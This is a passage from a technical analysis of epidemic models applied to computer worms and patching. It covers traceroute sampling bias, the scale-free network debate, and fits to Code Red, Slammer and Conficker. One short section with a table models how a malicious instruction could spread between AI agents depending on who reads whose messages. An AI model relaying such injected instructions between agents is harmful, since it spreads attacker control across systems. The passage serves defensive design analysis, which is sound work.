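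The map looked like a power law because it was missing links. It included most of the links of a node near the source, but for a distant node with 15 links it might include only the one by which a path arrives and the one by which it leaves. When Lakhina and colleagues repeated the simulation on a network with power-law degrees, the map again looked like a power law, so its shape could not show whether the underlying network had power-law degrees.

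*On the Bias of Traceroute Sampling* (Achlioptas, Kempe and colleagues, 2005) proved that a traceroute map made from a single source can show a power law with exponent 1 even if every node has the same degree. *Why Mapping the Internet is Hard* (Clauset and Moore) derived the same exponent for networks with random links, but only for degrees up to about the average. If the true degrees follow a power law, traceroute can underestimate the exponent, which exaggerates the hubs.

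This bias alone doesn't explain the published results, because their exponents are above 2 and missing links cannot make a node appear to have more links than it has. The bias makes the shape of the 1995 router map unreliable, but it doesn't show that the routers had similar degrees. It also applies less directly to the domain maps, which came from routing tables.

An incomplete map can make a network look safer from epidemics than it is. The epidemic threshold is 1/Λ, where Λ is the network's spectral radius, and adding links never lowers Λ. If every link on the map exists, the true Λ is therefore at least as large as the map's, and the true threshold is no higher.

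Another objection, made by Li and colleagues (2004) and by Willinger, Alderson and Doyle (2009), is that engineered router networks lack the central hubs of scale-free models. Latapy, Rotenberg and colleagues, in *Measuring the Degree Distribution of Routers in the Core Internet*, measured router degrees without mapping the network. They used several hundred computers at about 200 locations to probe random addresses, and counted the connections through which each router replied. Of about 5,600 core Internet routers, 75% had two links to other core routers and almost 20% had three. The highest degree was 29. The frequencies fell sharply beyond a degree of about 10, so Latapy and colleagues concluded that the distribution was not a power law.

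Their figures give a mean degree of 2.39 and a mean squared degree of 6.74. The degree-based threshold is 2.39/6.74 = 0.35, compared with 0.42 if every router had the mean degree. The router with 29 links would lower 1/Λ to 0.19 or less, but an infection with a rate only slightly above that value soon dies out around a single hub.

### What counts as scale-free

Broido and Clauset used 928 data sets, from food webs to road maps, to test the claim that most real networks are scale-free. For each network, they found the degree above which a power law fitted best. They then tested whether the data deviated from that power law by more than chance would explain, and compared the power law with four other distributions, including the log-normal, in which the logarithm of the degree follows a bell curve. The comparison with the log-normal favoured the log-normal in 48% of data sets and the power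 law in 12%, and was inconclusive in 40%.

The share of networks that count as scale-free depends heavily on the criterion:

| Study | Criterion | Networks | Share that meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broido and Clauset, strictest category | Plausible power law with an exponent between 2 and 3, no better alternative, in nearly every version of the network | 928 | 4% |
| Broido and Clauset, weakest direct evidence | Plausible power law for the highest degrees, in at least half of the versions | 928 | 29% |
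| Voitalov and colleagues | Three estimates all put the exponent below 5 | 115, including directed and two-type networks | 49% of those with ordinary two-way links |
| Serafino and colleagues | Samples of different sizes follow one rescaled curve | 185 | 27% strictly, another 23% loosely |

Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, were responding to the preprint of Broido and Clauset's paper. They objected that a test for an exact power law demands a purity that real networks cannot have. Even the simplest preferential-attachment model, with one link per new node, gives degree frequencies proportional to 1/[k(k + 1)(k + 2)], which approaches k^(−3) only at high degrees. They proposed that the fraction of nodes with a degree above k should have the form

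ℓ(k)·k^(−(α − 1)),

where ℓ(k) varies so slowly that, at high degrees, doubling k leaves it almost unchanged. The distribution can then have any shape below a fixed degree.

This definition is more realistic, but Voitalov and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot be tested on a finite network, because any observed set of degrees could be the irregular beginning of a power law. They therefore checked whether three estimates of the exponent agreed, and set an upper limit of 5 on the exponent, which they call arbitrary. The limit matters for epidemics because a network with an exponent between 3 and 5 counts as having a power-law degree distribution even though its degree-based threshold does not vanish.

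*Problems with classification, hypothesis testing, and estimator convergence* (2020) identifies an error in the power-law test. The paper's simulated networks grew by preferential attachment and had a known exponent of 2.1. In the smaller networks, the fitting procedure estimated the exponent incorrectly, and the test then wrongly rejected a power law.

No node can have more links than there are other nodes, so any power law in a real network's degree distribution must break off somewhere. Serafino, Cimini and colleagues (2019), in *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects*, reasoned that if the network's size is the only cause, the break should move predictably as the network shrinks. They deleted nodes at random until a quarter, half or three quarters remained, and checked whether rescaling made the degree curves coincide. The method correctly classified networks grown by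 preferential attachment but could not reliably distinguish power laws from very broad log-normals.

The share of networks found to be scale-free also depends on which networks are included. Fungal growth networks made up 28% of Broido and Clauset's data sets, and none of them was scale-free. Without them, the share of data sets with at least the weakest direct evidence of scale-free structure rises from 29% to 40%. Serafino and colleagues excluded the fungal networks as near-duplicates, along with more than 100 similar Internet maps.

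The studies agree more about the Internet than about networks in general. About half of the domain maps in Broido and Clauset's collection met their second-strictest standard, which also requires an exponent between 2 and 3. In the finite-size study, ten of 13 computer networks passed at least loosely. By contrast, no social networks met either of Broido and Clauset's two strictest standards, and 69% failed the finite-size test. This is a problem for Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's assumption, because email viruses spread through social contacts.

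### Which network a replicator uses

Each node on a domain map is an entire provider, company or university, and the map does not show which of the computers inside that organization exchange files or messages. An email virus can pass between two computers without infecting any of the routers in between. It spreads through the network formed by people's address books. *Email networks and the spread of computer viruses* (Newman, Forrest and Balthrop, 2002) measured this network at a large university.

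Newman and colleagues collected address books from a system with 27,841 users and kept the 16,881 users who had read their email in the previous 90 days. A link ran from user A to user B if B's address was in A's book. About a quarter of users had an address book, and the average user had 3.4 outgoing links. The share of users listed in a given number of books fell exponentially as that number rose. The share with a given number of addresses in their own book fell somewhat more slowly, but still faster than a power law. Newman and colleagues note that a weaker form of preferential attachment could explain the slower decline, since people with large address books are likely to add more names.

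The network could still have a low threshold. On a one-way network, an infection reaches a user in proportion to the number of books that list that user, and leaves in proportion to the size of the user's own book. If links are otherwise random, the threshold is

β/δ = ⟨k⟩/⟨k_in·k_out⟩,

where k_in and k_out are a user's incoming and outgoing links, and ⟨k⟩ is the mean of either. People with large address books tended to appear in many other books, which raises the mean product. The published figures imply a product of about 54, and hence a threshold of roughly 3.4/54 = 0.06. The mean degree alone would suggest 0.30. Unevenness therefore lowers the threshold about fivefold in a network without a power law.

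The direction of the links also limits how far a virus can spread. Even if every message infected its recipient, it could reach only about 54% of users, because many had no links or could not be reached from the main group. These figures come from one university and exclude links to and from outsiders.

A randomly scanning worm tries addresses without regard to physical links or social contacts, so every vulnerable computer can reach every other. The number of links each router has therefore doesn't affect the contact limit that Sellke and colleagues calculated for such worms, which depends only on the share of addresses that are vulnerable. The physical network matters only if it blocks or delays the worm's attempts.

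Software packages (reusable pieces of software) often depend on other packages, so malicious code in one popular package can reach many others. But if the dependencies contain no loops, code that spreads only from a package to those that depend on it can never return to where it started. The spectral radius of such a network is zero, and the outbreak ends after the longest chain of dependencies, no matter how many packages it reaches. To keep spreading, a replicator needs a route back to packages earlier in the chain, such as an infected developer's computer with permission to publish changes to them. The threshold then depends on who can change which packages as well as on the dependencies. A highly uneven distribution of dependants among packages indicates how large a single cascade could be, but not whether the infection can sustain itself.

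For an instruction that spreads between AI agents, the links show which agents read one another's messages. The people who build a system of agents largely choose this network. An invented system of 100 agents, with the same infection rate β on every link, shows how much their choice matters:

| Who reads whose messages | Λ | Threshold 1/Λ |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in a line read only their immediate neighbours | 2.0 | 0.50 |
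| One coordinator exchanges messages with 99 workers | 9.9 | 0.10 |
| All agents read one shared message board | 99 | 0.01 |

The shared board has the lowest threshold even though every agent has the same degree, so someone looking only for a power law would miss the most dangerous layout. The thresholds become equal if each infected agent divides a fixed total infection rate among its links.

### What depends on the dispute

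The degree-based threshold depends only on the mean and mean squared degree, and calculating 1/Λ for any known network doesn't require fitting a degree distribution. Broido and Clauset accept that scale-free models can be useful for locating an epidemic threshold even when the real degrees are very uneven but not scale-free.

The type of distribution matters more when researchers extrapolate to larger networks. For a log-normal distribution, the threshold is e^(−σ²)/⟨k⟩, where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the degree. With a mean degree of 9 and σ = 1.5, the threshold is about 0.012 in any large network. For a power law with exponent 2.5 and the same mean degree, it is 0.015 at 10,000 nodes but only 0.0007 at 100 million. Data from the smaller network might fit both distributions, even though the thresholds for the larger one differ about 17-fold. The difference may be smaller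 for SIS infections. If Boguñá and colleagues are right that hubs can reinfect one another over long distances, the threshold also vanishes for log-normal networks, because their degree frequencies fall more slowly than exponentially.

In a single network, missing the hubs can cause a larger error than choosing the wrong distribution. In the earlier example, 1% of nodes are hubs with 400 links and the rest have four. A random sample of 100 nodes from that network contains no hub 37% of the time. The threshold estimated from such a sample would be 0.25, about 50 times the true value of 0.005.

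## How well the models predicted Code Red, Slammer and Conficker

A worm that tries Internet addresses at random is a good test of the simplest epidemic models because it comes close to the uniform mixing they assume. Roessler (2001), in *Code Red, Virus Growth, and some misunderstandings*, rejected the scale-free model that a security website had applied to Code Red for this reason. Random scanning also makes an outbreak easier to measure, since any block of addresses receives a predictable share of all attempts. Code Red in 2001 and Slammer in 2003 spread this way. Conficker, which appeared in 2008, spread by several routes and persisted for years.

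### Code Red's first day

Code Red infected web servers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched on 26 June 2001. The first version appeared on 12 July and spread slowly because a programming error made every copy try the same lists of addresses in the same order. New copies therefore mostly repeated attempts that earlier ones had made. A corrected version, in which each copy chose its own random addresses, began to spread on 19 July.

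In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown recorded the outbreak using a block of mostly unused addresses, 1/256 of the Internet's address space, and two smaller networks. They counted an address as infected if it tried at least twice to contact nonexistent machines. In less than 14 hours they found more than 359,000 infected addresses, with up to 2,000 new ones a minute. At 16:30 UTC, close to the peak, a filter against the worm's traffic cut off their main monitor. They had to rely on sampled records after that, so nobody knows how long the peak lasted.

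About eight hours after the worm stopped spreading, Stuart Staniford, who ran a small security company, posted a model to a mailing list. He called it "late night, hasty math". Staniford (2001), in *Code-Red: An analytic model of its spread*, used the SIS equation with no removal:

di/dt = βi(1 − i),

whose solution is the logistic curve

i(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(t − t₀))).

Here t₀ is the time at which half of the vulnerable machines are infected. Staniford fitted the curve by hand to hourly counts of connection attempts at the Chemical Abstracts Service in Ohio and got β = 1.8. Early in the outbreak, each infected server therefore found about 1.8 others an hour. In a later paper, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, gave the other two values as t₀ = 11.9 hours and a ceiling of 510,000 attempts an hour. These produce the right-hand column:

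| Hour of 19 July, local time | Attempts recorded | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 16,819 | 2,700 |
| 10 | 36,589 | 16,000 |
| 11 | 116,083 | 84,000 |
| 12 | 295,348 | 278,000 |
| 13 | 466,542 | 448,000 |
| 14 | 520,973 | 499,000 |
| 15 | 513,513 | 508,000 |
| 16 | 513,894 | 510,000 |

Staniford deliberately kept the curve a little low because the site was already receiving about 13,000 attempts an hour before the outbreak. Moore and colleagues compared the same kind of curve with their own count of infected addresses, using β = 1.6. Staniford's value implies that infections grew about sixfold an hour at first, compared with about fivefold for Moore's.

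Staniford fitted the model after the event, but the fit led him to argue that the worm of 19 July must be a new version with a corrected random number generator. Copies of the earlier version shared one list of addresses, so they would have spread at a steady pace instead of exponentially. Researchers who took the program apart later confirmed his conclusion.

### What the stop date hid

Code Red's author had programmed it to stop spreading at midnight UTC and begin an attack on the White House website, so the cumulative count of infected addresses levelled off at about 359,000. This plateau does not measure how many machines were vulnerable. Moore and colleagues noted that growth was already slowing before midnight, but that the worm would have infected more machines without the cutoff.

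Researchers disagree about how close Code Red came to infecting every vulnerable server. Staniford and colleagues concluded that it had found most of them, because the number of infection attempts levelled off a few hours before midnight. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, estimated that only about 60% of the vulnerable servers online had been infected by 19:00 UTC. They noted that attempts fell in the last few hours before midnight, which an equation without removal cannot reproduce.

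Their two-factor model adds countermeasures and congestion. With q for the fraction of machines that people protect before infection, and r for the fraction removed after infection, the equations are

ds/dt = −β₀(1 − i)^η·si − μs(i + r),

di/dt = β₀(1 − i)^η·si − δi,

dr/dt = δi, dq/dt = μs(i + r).

The μ term represents growing awareness. The more machines have been infected so far, the faster people protect the rest. The factor (1 − i)^η represents congestion, which slows every copy's search for new machines. Zou and colleagues used η = 3, so when 30% of vulnerable machines are infected, the infection rate is about a third of its initial value.

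The model reproduced both the early rise and the late fall in attempts. But Zou and colleagues chose the infection rate, the removal rate, μ and η to match the Code Red data, and a model with more adjustable parameters usually fits better. The 60% estimate depends on the values they chose.

Separate evidence for the two factors is mixed. Zou and colleagues reported that more than 150,000 of the infected machines had gone silent before midnight, which suggests extensive countermeasures. But Moore and colleagues found that most machines stopped in the last hour of the day, and attributed the large rise in inactive machines to the worm's programmed stop. Some routers failed under the load, but researchers disagreed about whether congestion had disrupted routing across the Internet. Neither group measured the infection rate directly as it fell. A few more hours of spread might have shown whether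 the worm was running out of targets or being slowed by countermeasures and congestion, but it stopped spreading at midnight.

### A forecast during the August outbreak

Code Red was programmed to resume spreading on 1 August, and computers with wrong clocks had kept it circulating until then. People knew the restart date from reading the code. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that no epidemic model could have predicted either the stop or the restart.

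During the second outbreak, at 17:00 UTC on 1 August, Staniford (2001), in *Re: CodeRed Activity*, fitted the logistic curve to another site's counts and estimated β at about 0.75 an hour. From this he predicted that the worm would run out of new machines "early this afternoon" and inferred that there were about 45% as many vulnerable hosts as in July. He could compare the two months this way because a copy that tries random addresses at a fixed speed finds new machines in proportion to the number that are vulnerable.

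The predicted timing was about right. Moore and colleagues found that new infections peaked between 14:00 and 16:00 UTC and stayed above 20,000 an hour until about 17:00, after which the worm approached saturation. A logistic curve with β = 0.7 and its midpoint at 15:00 UTC reaches 95% of its ceiling shortly after noon in California, where Staniford was writing. New infections had already begun to fall when he posted his forecast, but his counts ended at least five hours before he posted, and before the peak. That evening, Staniford (2001) reported in *CRv2 August 1st dynamics* that the worm had "pretty much saturated" and put β at about 0.7.

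The forecast of size is harder to confirm. Moore and colleagues counted about 275,000 infected addresses by the end of 1 August, 77% of the July total rather than the forecast 45%. They also surveyed machines infected in July and found that only about 32% of those that responded had been patched before the worm returned. Both figures suggest more than half of the vulnerable machines remained. Neither figure is conclusive, because the worm had more hours to spread in August than in July, and the survey could not check machines that had been disconnected or shielded. The infection rate could also have fallen for other reasons, such as fewer vulnerable machines being on.

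The estimate of β also contained a mistake. The site's operator had noticed attempts rising by about 75% an hour, and Staniford took this as agreeing with his β of 0.75. But machines infected early in an hour infect others before the hour ends, so growth of 75% an hour corresponds to β = ln 1.75 ≈ 0.56. A β of 0.75 would more than double the infections every hour.

The outbreak became harder to measure as it went on. Between 2 and 16 August, Moore and colleagues saw about two million infected addresses, but never more than 143,000 active in any ten minutes. Many Internet providers gave a computer a new address each time it connected, so one infected machine could be counted many times. Several machines behind a shared connection could also be counted as one. Moore and colleagues concluded that addresses are a poor measure of infected machines over periods longer than a day. A model fitted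 to the cumulative count would treat changes of address as new infections.

The number of active Code Red infections rose at about 8 a.m. local time and fell in the evening. Moore and colleagues suspected that the cause was office computers whose users did not know they were running a web server. Staniford and colleagues report that Code Red also kept returning each month, with more infected machines each time, and that they did not know why. The simple equation leaves out both the daily cycle and the monthly returns.

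### Slammer and the limits of bandwidth

Slammer began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Unlike Code Red, Slammer didn't have to wait for replies from the addresses it tried. It sent each one a single small packet, so its speed was limited mainly by the capacity of each infected machine's connection. Early in the outbreak, infected machines averaged about 4,000 attempts a second, compared with about 11 for Code Red.

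The best early record of Slammer's spread came from an unused network at the University of Wisconsin that logged every packet it received, but the logging failed after about two minutes and 40 seconds. Faults in Slammer's random number generator also limited each copy to part of the address space, so many copies never contacted a monitored network. The 74,856 infected addresses researchers recorded in the first half hour are therefore a minimum. The total number of attempts was easier to estimate, because the gaps in different copies' searches roughly cancelled out.

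*Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003), by the same authors, fitted a logistic curve after the outbreak to infection attempts reported by firewalls, with a growth rate β of 6.7 per minute. The curve fitted very well until the number of attempts abruptly levelled off, as connections filled up and some networks failed. Paxson and Moore, in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, say that the worm behaved like a classic random scanner for about the first 40 seconds. At a β of 6.7 per minute, infections would grow nearly 90-fold in that time.

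The worldwide total peaked at about 55 million attempts a second, less than three minutes after the start. That was an average of about 730 a second for each of the 75,000 infected machines, less than a fifth of the early average. From then on, new infections added little to the total because they competed with existing ones for the same capacity.

While β is constant, the number of infection attempts per second grows with the number of infected machines. Once limited bandwidth fixes the total at 55 million a second, each address receives an attempt about every 78 seconds on average. The number of vulnerable machines not yet infected then halves every 54 seconds, however many are already infected. With a constant β of 6.7 a minute, Slammer would have spread from one machine to 90% of 75,000 in about two minutes. The bandwidth limit prolonged the last part of the outbreak, but not by enough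 for people to intervene. Many sites began to block Slammer's traffic within an hour, but nearly all the vulnerable machines were already infected.

The analysis also gives doubling times of 8.5 seconds for Slammer and about 37 minutes for Code Red, which are often quoted in comparisons of the two. Both figures seem to be 1/β, since a β of 7 per minute (the rounded estimate for Slammer) gives 8.6 seconds and a β of 1.6 per hour gives 37.5 minutes. In the logistic model, the early doubling time is (ln 2)/β, or about six seconds for Slammer and 26 minutes for Code Red. The July counts support the shorter time for Code Red. With the background subtracted, attempts at the Chemical Abstracts Service rose 4.4-fold between hours 10 and 11, while a doubling time of 37 minutes would give only a threefold rise.

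### Conficker's several routes

Conficker's variants spread in different ways, so no single infection rate could describe them all. The first appeared in November 2008, a month after Microsoft had patched the Windows flaw it used, and searched for vulnerable machines over the network. A second variant, released at the end of December, could also spread through USB drives and shared folders with weak passwords, which let it reach patched machines. A variant released in March 2009 could not infect new machines and arrived as an update on those already infected.

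Random scanning is harder to model when a worm prefers nearby addresses, because the model must then include how vulnerable machines cluster in the address space. Staniford and colleagues met this problem with Code Red II, a worm of August 2001 unrelated to Code Red, which sent only one attempt in eight to a completely random address. More than six years after the Conficker outbreak, Zhang, Zhou and Chain (2015), in *Hybrid Epidemics*, modelled the worm with local, neighbourhood and global searches, and estimated the parameters from the first day of network data. They concluded that none of the three searches would have caused a successful epidemic alone. The same effect appears in a next-generation matrix when host types can sustain an infection together but not separately. One day of data cannot explain why Conficker lasted so long.

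The number of machines Conficker infected was never settled. Estimates for January 2009 ranged from about nine million to 15 million, while Microsoft's security products were finding about 1.7 million infected machines in 2010 and 2011. These figures come from different dates and methods, so the difference between them doesn't show how much Conficker declined. Researchers who registered the domain names that Conficker contacted could count the IP addresses that connected, but changing and shared addresses distorted these counts, as they had for Code Red.

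Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used such records to compare Conficker's growth, peak and decay between countries. Nearly a million machines were still infected six years after defenders took over the worm's domain names. The logistic equation has no removal term, so it cannot produce this rise and decline. Clean-up would explain the decline, but a long plateau in which individual machines recover also requires reinfection, as in the SIS model.

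### Fits and forecasts

| Worm | Early growth | Where the simple model failed | When researchers made the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, July 2001 | Logistic, β = 1.6 to 1.8 an hour | Fall in attempts before midnight, then the programmed stop | Hours after the worm stopped |
| Code Red, August 2001 | Logistic, β about 0.7 an hour | Daily cycle and monthly returns | During the outbreak |
| Slammer, 2003 | Logistic, β about 7 a minute | Bandwidth ran out within three minutes | After the outbreak |
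| Conficker, from 2008 | Several kinds of search combined | Long plateau and slow decline | Years later |

Only one of these fits, the one in Staniford's message of 1 August, was also a forecast. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver had argued before Slammer that much faster worms were possible, and the Slammer analysis describes this as a successful prediction. But the prediction was about what a worm could do, and it gave no date, growth rate or number of infected machines for an actual outbreak.

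Forecasting the final size is difficult because the early part of a logistic curve contains almost no information about its ceiling. While few machines are infected, their number grows as e^(βt) whether 100,000 or ten million are vulnerable. For a random scanner, a second measurement can supply what is missing. If each copy makes a attempts in some unit of time and V of the 2^32 addresses are vulnerable, then β = aV/2^32, and so

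V = β·2^32/a.

For Code Red, 11 attempts a second and β = 1.8 an hour give a V of about 195,000 vulnerable machines, just over half of the 359,000 addresses that Moore and colleagues counted. Some of those machines may have been switched off during the early growth, and the figure of 11 attempts a second is approximate. For Slammer, 4,000 attempts a second and β = 6.7 a minute give about 120,000, which is consistent with the recorded minimum of 74,856. The method may therefore give the right order of magnitude in the middle of an outbreak, but only for a worm that searches at random and at a known speed.

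Chance also limits forecasts made at the start of an outbreak. Zou and colleagues ran their simulation 100 times and found that the runs never differed by more than 0.23% of the population, so they treated the spread of a worm as nearly deterministic. Their runs began with ten infected hosts, and at first each host found its next target after a fixed delay. Rohloff and Basar stress that the spread of random-scanning worms is fundamentally random. If infections occur at random times and the outbreak begins with one machine, chance events early on make the whole curve earlier or later, with a standard deviation of about 1.28/β, or 43 minutes for Code Red and 11 seconds for Slammer. The shape of the curve hardly changes, so a fit made after the event can account for the shift by adjusting t₀, but a forecast made at the moment of release would have to include it as an error.

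### Worms that left few records

None of these fits tests the epidemic threshold. To bring R down to 1, defenders would have had to clean infected machines within an average of about half an hour for Code Red and nine seconds for Slammer. Both worms were so far above the threshold that an equation without removal described their early growth. The fits show how a replicator spreads when R is large, but not whether the models can correctly predict what happens when R is 0.9 or 1.1.

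Worms close to the threshold seldom leave enough data to fit a model. Moore and colleagues mention several worms that had only limited spread between 1988 and 2001. Zou and colleagues wrote that new viruses and worms appeared almost every day but few spread widely, which they attributed to cleaning, patching and filtering. They gave no infection or removal rates for the ones that failed. As with the viruses missing from IBM's records, other explanations are possible, such as faulty code or bad luck early on. Nobody can calculate how often a new worm succeeds without a record of how many worms people released and how far each one spread, and the worms that spread widely are not representative of the rest.

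Code Red gave researchers an unusual chance to compare a worm that spread poorly, its first version, with a nearly identical one that spread well. The two versions used the same flaw a week apart and differed mainly in how they chose addresses. Whether a worm found every vulnerable machine therefore depended on how it chose addresses, as well as on how many such machines there were and how quickly people patched them. The comparison was possible partly because the first version's fixed lists happened to include 23 addresses in the block that Moore and colleagues were monitoring. These were all near the beginning of the lists, so the researchers could detect each newly infected machine within minutes. The first three machines they detected were not on the worm's lists, which suggests that somebody had infected them by hand to start the outbreak.

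## How fast infected machines are patched, cleaned or shut down

Early in the Code Red outbreak, each infected server infected about 1.8 others an hour. Owners could have stopped the worm only by cleaning servers within an average of 33 minutes (1/1.8 hours) of infection. Measured removal times for real machines range from days to years.

### From a half-life to a removal rate

Researchers often report removal as a half-life, the time it takes owners to fix half of the affected machines. If every machine has the same constant chance δ of removal per day, a fraction e^(−δt) remains after t days. Setting this to one half gives

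δ = ln 2 / half-life.

If infected machines are removed at a constant rate δ, the average lifetime of an infection, 1/δ, is 1.44 times the half-life. A half-life of nine days gives δ = 0.077 per day and an average lifetime of 13 days. For Code Red, an average lifetime of 33 minutes would have required a half-life of 23 minutes.

The conversion fails when the chance of removal differs between machines or changes over time. A half-life measured in the first week then mostly describes the machines that owners fix quickly. The conversion also gives the wrong quantity for most patching studies, because they track machines that are vulnerable but not infected. Those studies measure how fast susceptible hosts disappear, not how long infections last.

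If cleaned machines can catch the infection again, the number of infected machines falls at the rate δ − βs, so treating the rate of decline as δ also underestimates how fast machines are cleaned. A population that shrinks by 1% a week might consist of machines that stay infected for about two years on average and infect no others, or of machines that owners clean after an average of ten weeks, each of which infects an average of 0.9 others before then.

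### Patching starts fast and then stalls

On 30 July 2002 the developers of OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic, announced a flaw that let attackers take over a server. Rescorla (2003), in *Security holes... Who cares?*, tested 891 web servers repeatedly to see when their administrators fixed it. They had fixed 23% after one week and just under a third after two, and then almost stopped. The percentage still vulnerable after t days roughly followed

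36e^(−0.11t) + 60.

The exponential part has a half-life of 6.3 days, but it covers only about a third of the servers. Almost 60% of servers were still vulnerable on 13 September, when a worm called Slapper, which used the flaw, came to public notice. If the first week's pace had continued, the half-life would have been 19 days and 19% of servers would have been vulnerable by then.

The Slapper worm set off a second round of patching, and the share of machines still vulnerable was levelling off towards about a third. Rescorla suggested that administrators fall into three groups of similar size: those who patch when they hear of a flaw, those who wait until attacks circulate, and those who do nothing.

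The share of servers still vulnerable when patching levels off matters more to an epidemic than the half-life of the vulnerable population. Suppose a worm has R = 4 when every server is vulnerable, and that the patched servers are a random selection. R falls to 2.4 if 60% are still vulnerable and to 1.3 if a third are, so the worm keeps spreading in both cases. Patching until 60% remain vulnerable would stop only worms that start with an R below about 1.7. Patching until a third remain raises that limit to 3, but administrators reached that level only after a worm was already spreading.

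The servers in the sample were also not independent. Two large hosting companies each fixed many servers at once, which produced visible jumps in the curve. After 27 days, 15% of the servers at one of them, Verio, were still vulnerable, compared with 71% of those in groups of one to four. Another hosting company waited until Slapper appeared before fixing any of its servers, then fixed them all.

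Heartbleed, an OpenSSL flaw announced in April 2014, drew much more publicity, but patching slowed in the same way. Kudelski Security (2014) scanned the whole Internet on four consecutive days and found 1.76 million vulnerable machines on the first day and 1.47 million on the last. The number fell by 9.3%, then 6.1%, then 2.4%. The first of these daily rates implies a half-life of seven days, and the last implies 29 days. The last fall was between a Saturday and a Sunday, which may explain part of the slowdown.

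*Despite patching efforts 300K servers are still vulnerable to Heartbleed* (Constantin, 2014) reported in June 2014 that administrators had patched almost 300,000 servers in the first month but only about 9,000 in the most recent one, leaving around 300,000 vulnerable. At the later rate, halving that number would have taken about two years. These counts come from a different scan than Kudelski Security's and cannot be combined with them.

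Notifying the remaining administrators prompted some of them to patch. Researchers contacted the operators of more than 500,000 unpatched systems in two waves, so that they could compare those they had notified with those they had not yet notified. According to the abstract of their talk to the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, notification increased the patching rate by nearly 50%.

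A computer can remain vulnerable after a program on it is patched. *The Attack of the Clones* (2015) analysed how 8.4 million Windows computers received patches for 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten common applications. It identified multiple installations and shared code as a threat, because they can leave several copies of the same flaw on a computer and a patch may fix only one.

### Known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025

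The most detailed recent figures cover vulnerabilities that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists as already used in attacks. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) draws on more than a billion records from over 10,000 organizations between 2022 and 2025. Each record is one vulnerability on one machine. The last column below converts the company's 2025 percentages into the half-life that each period would imply on its own:

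| Days since CISA listed the vulnerability | Records still open, start to end | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 86% to 68% | 21 days |
| 7 to 28 | 68% to 35% | 22 days |
| 28 to 91 | 35% to 21% | 82 days |
| 91 to 182 | 21% to 13% | 147 days |
| 182 to 364 | 13% to 9% | 317 days |

If the 527 million records for 2025 had kept closing at the average rate of the first 28 days, only about 4,000 would have been open after a year, but Qualys counted about 47 million. The figures near the end of the year are less certain because vulnerabilities listed late in the period were observed for less time.

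The share of records still open after 28 days fell from 45% in 2022 to 27% in 2024, then rose to 35% in 2025. Yet the median time from detection to closure was nine days in both 2024 and 2025. The median includes only closed records, so it can stay the same or improve while more and more machines never get a patch.

Qualys attributes the setback to workload, since the number of records grew by 78% in a year. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), written by Qualys's head of threat research, adds that Verizon used the data in its annual report on breaches and suggested that patching might have a "speed of light", or maximum speed, when it depends on human approval. Between 58% and 63% of records were still open a week after detection in all four years, which supports this idea. But the mix of vulnerabilities and organizations changed over those years, and Qualys sells the automated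 patching that it recommends as the remedy.

Patching looks much slower than nine days in Verizon's headline numbers. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports that the median time to fully patch a listed vulnerability was 43 days in 2025, up from 32 the year before, among more than 13,000 organizations. These organizations fully fixed only 26% of such vulnerabilities, down from 38%.

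The two figures may differ partly because they count different things. If a vulnerability counts as fully patched only when an organization has fixed its last affected machine, the slowest machine determines the time. With ten machines that each have a nine-day half-life, the last is fixed after about 38 days on average. A modeller therefore cannot use either figure directly as δ.

Even the shorter time is far too slow to stop a worm like Code Red. If owners cleaned infected servers with a half-life of nine days, R would be about 560, and preventing growth would require 99.8% of servers to be immune before the worm arrived. Cleaning at that rate would stop a replicator only if each infected host took more than 13 days on average to infect another.

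### Six years of Conficker

Records of clean-up are much rarer than records of patching. The longest comes from the web domains that Conficker contacted for instructions. Defenders registered these domains and pointed them at a sinkhole, a set of servers that only logged the visitors. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari and colleagues compared 62 countries using the logs from February 2009 to September 2014.

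Asghari and colleagues counted addresses per hour to limit the distortion from changing addresses. A weekly count would have made Germany look far worse than the Netherlands, because a German home connection typically got a new address every day, while a Dutch one could keep its address for months. The hourly count misses machines that are switched off, but this doesn't bias the rate of decline as long as the share of machines online stays about the same.

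In each country infections grew, levelled off and then declined by a nearly constant percentage per week. At the median rate of decline, 0.9% a week or 37% a year, infections halved about every 18 months. The botnet shrank by about 23% a year in the slowest countries and by more than half in the fastest. At their peaks, infections ranged from 0.01% to over 1% of broadband subscribers. Countries with less developed information technology and more unlicensed software tended to have higher peaks.

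Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, ran national programmes in which Internet providers told customers about infections and helped to remove them. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that the Conficker worm declined faster in these countries than in others (p = 0.54). Because there were only about half a dozen such programmes, the test could have missed a moderate effect, though not a very large one.

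Most infected machines in these countries were on the networks of consumer Internet providers, so lack of reach does not explain why the programmes failed. Participants in Germany and the Netherlands said they had passed the Conficker data to providers, who may have ignored it because the attackers had lost control of the botnet. Staff in Germany also said much of the country's response came before its centre opened in 2010. The Netherlands was a partial exception, as consumer providers' share of its infected machines fell from 72% in 2010 to 37% in 2013, so clean-up was faster on their networks than elsewhere.

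The decline of 0.9% a week is a minimum for δ, because reinfections may have offset some of the owners' cleaning. Asghari and colleagues tried the SIR model, which fitted fairly well. But it assumes that cleaned machines are never reinfected, although reinfection is a serious problem for some companies, and in some countries different combinations of rates fitted the data equally well. They therefore chose a purely descriptive curve, so their estimates don't separate cleaning from reinfection.

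The estimates also include machines that people threw away. Infected machines appeared to be cleaned even more slowly than Windows XP computers were replaced, so many infections may have ended only when the owner bought a new machine. Conficker made itself harder to remove by switching off Windows updates and blocking security websites.

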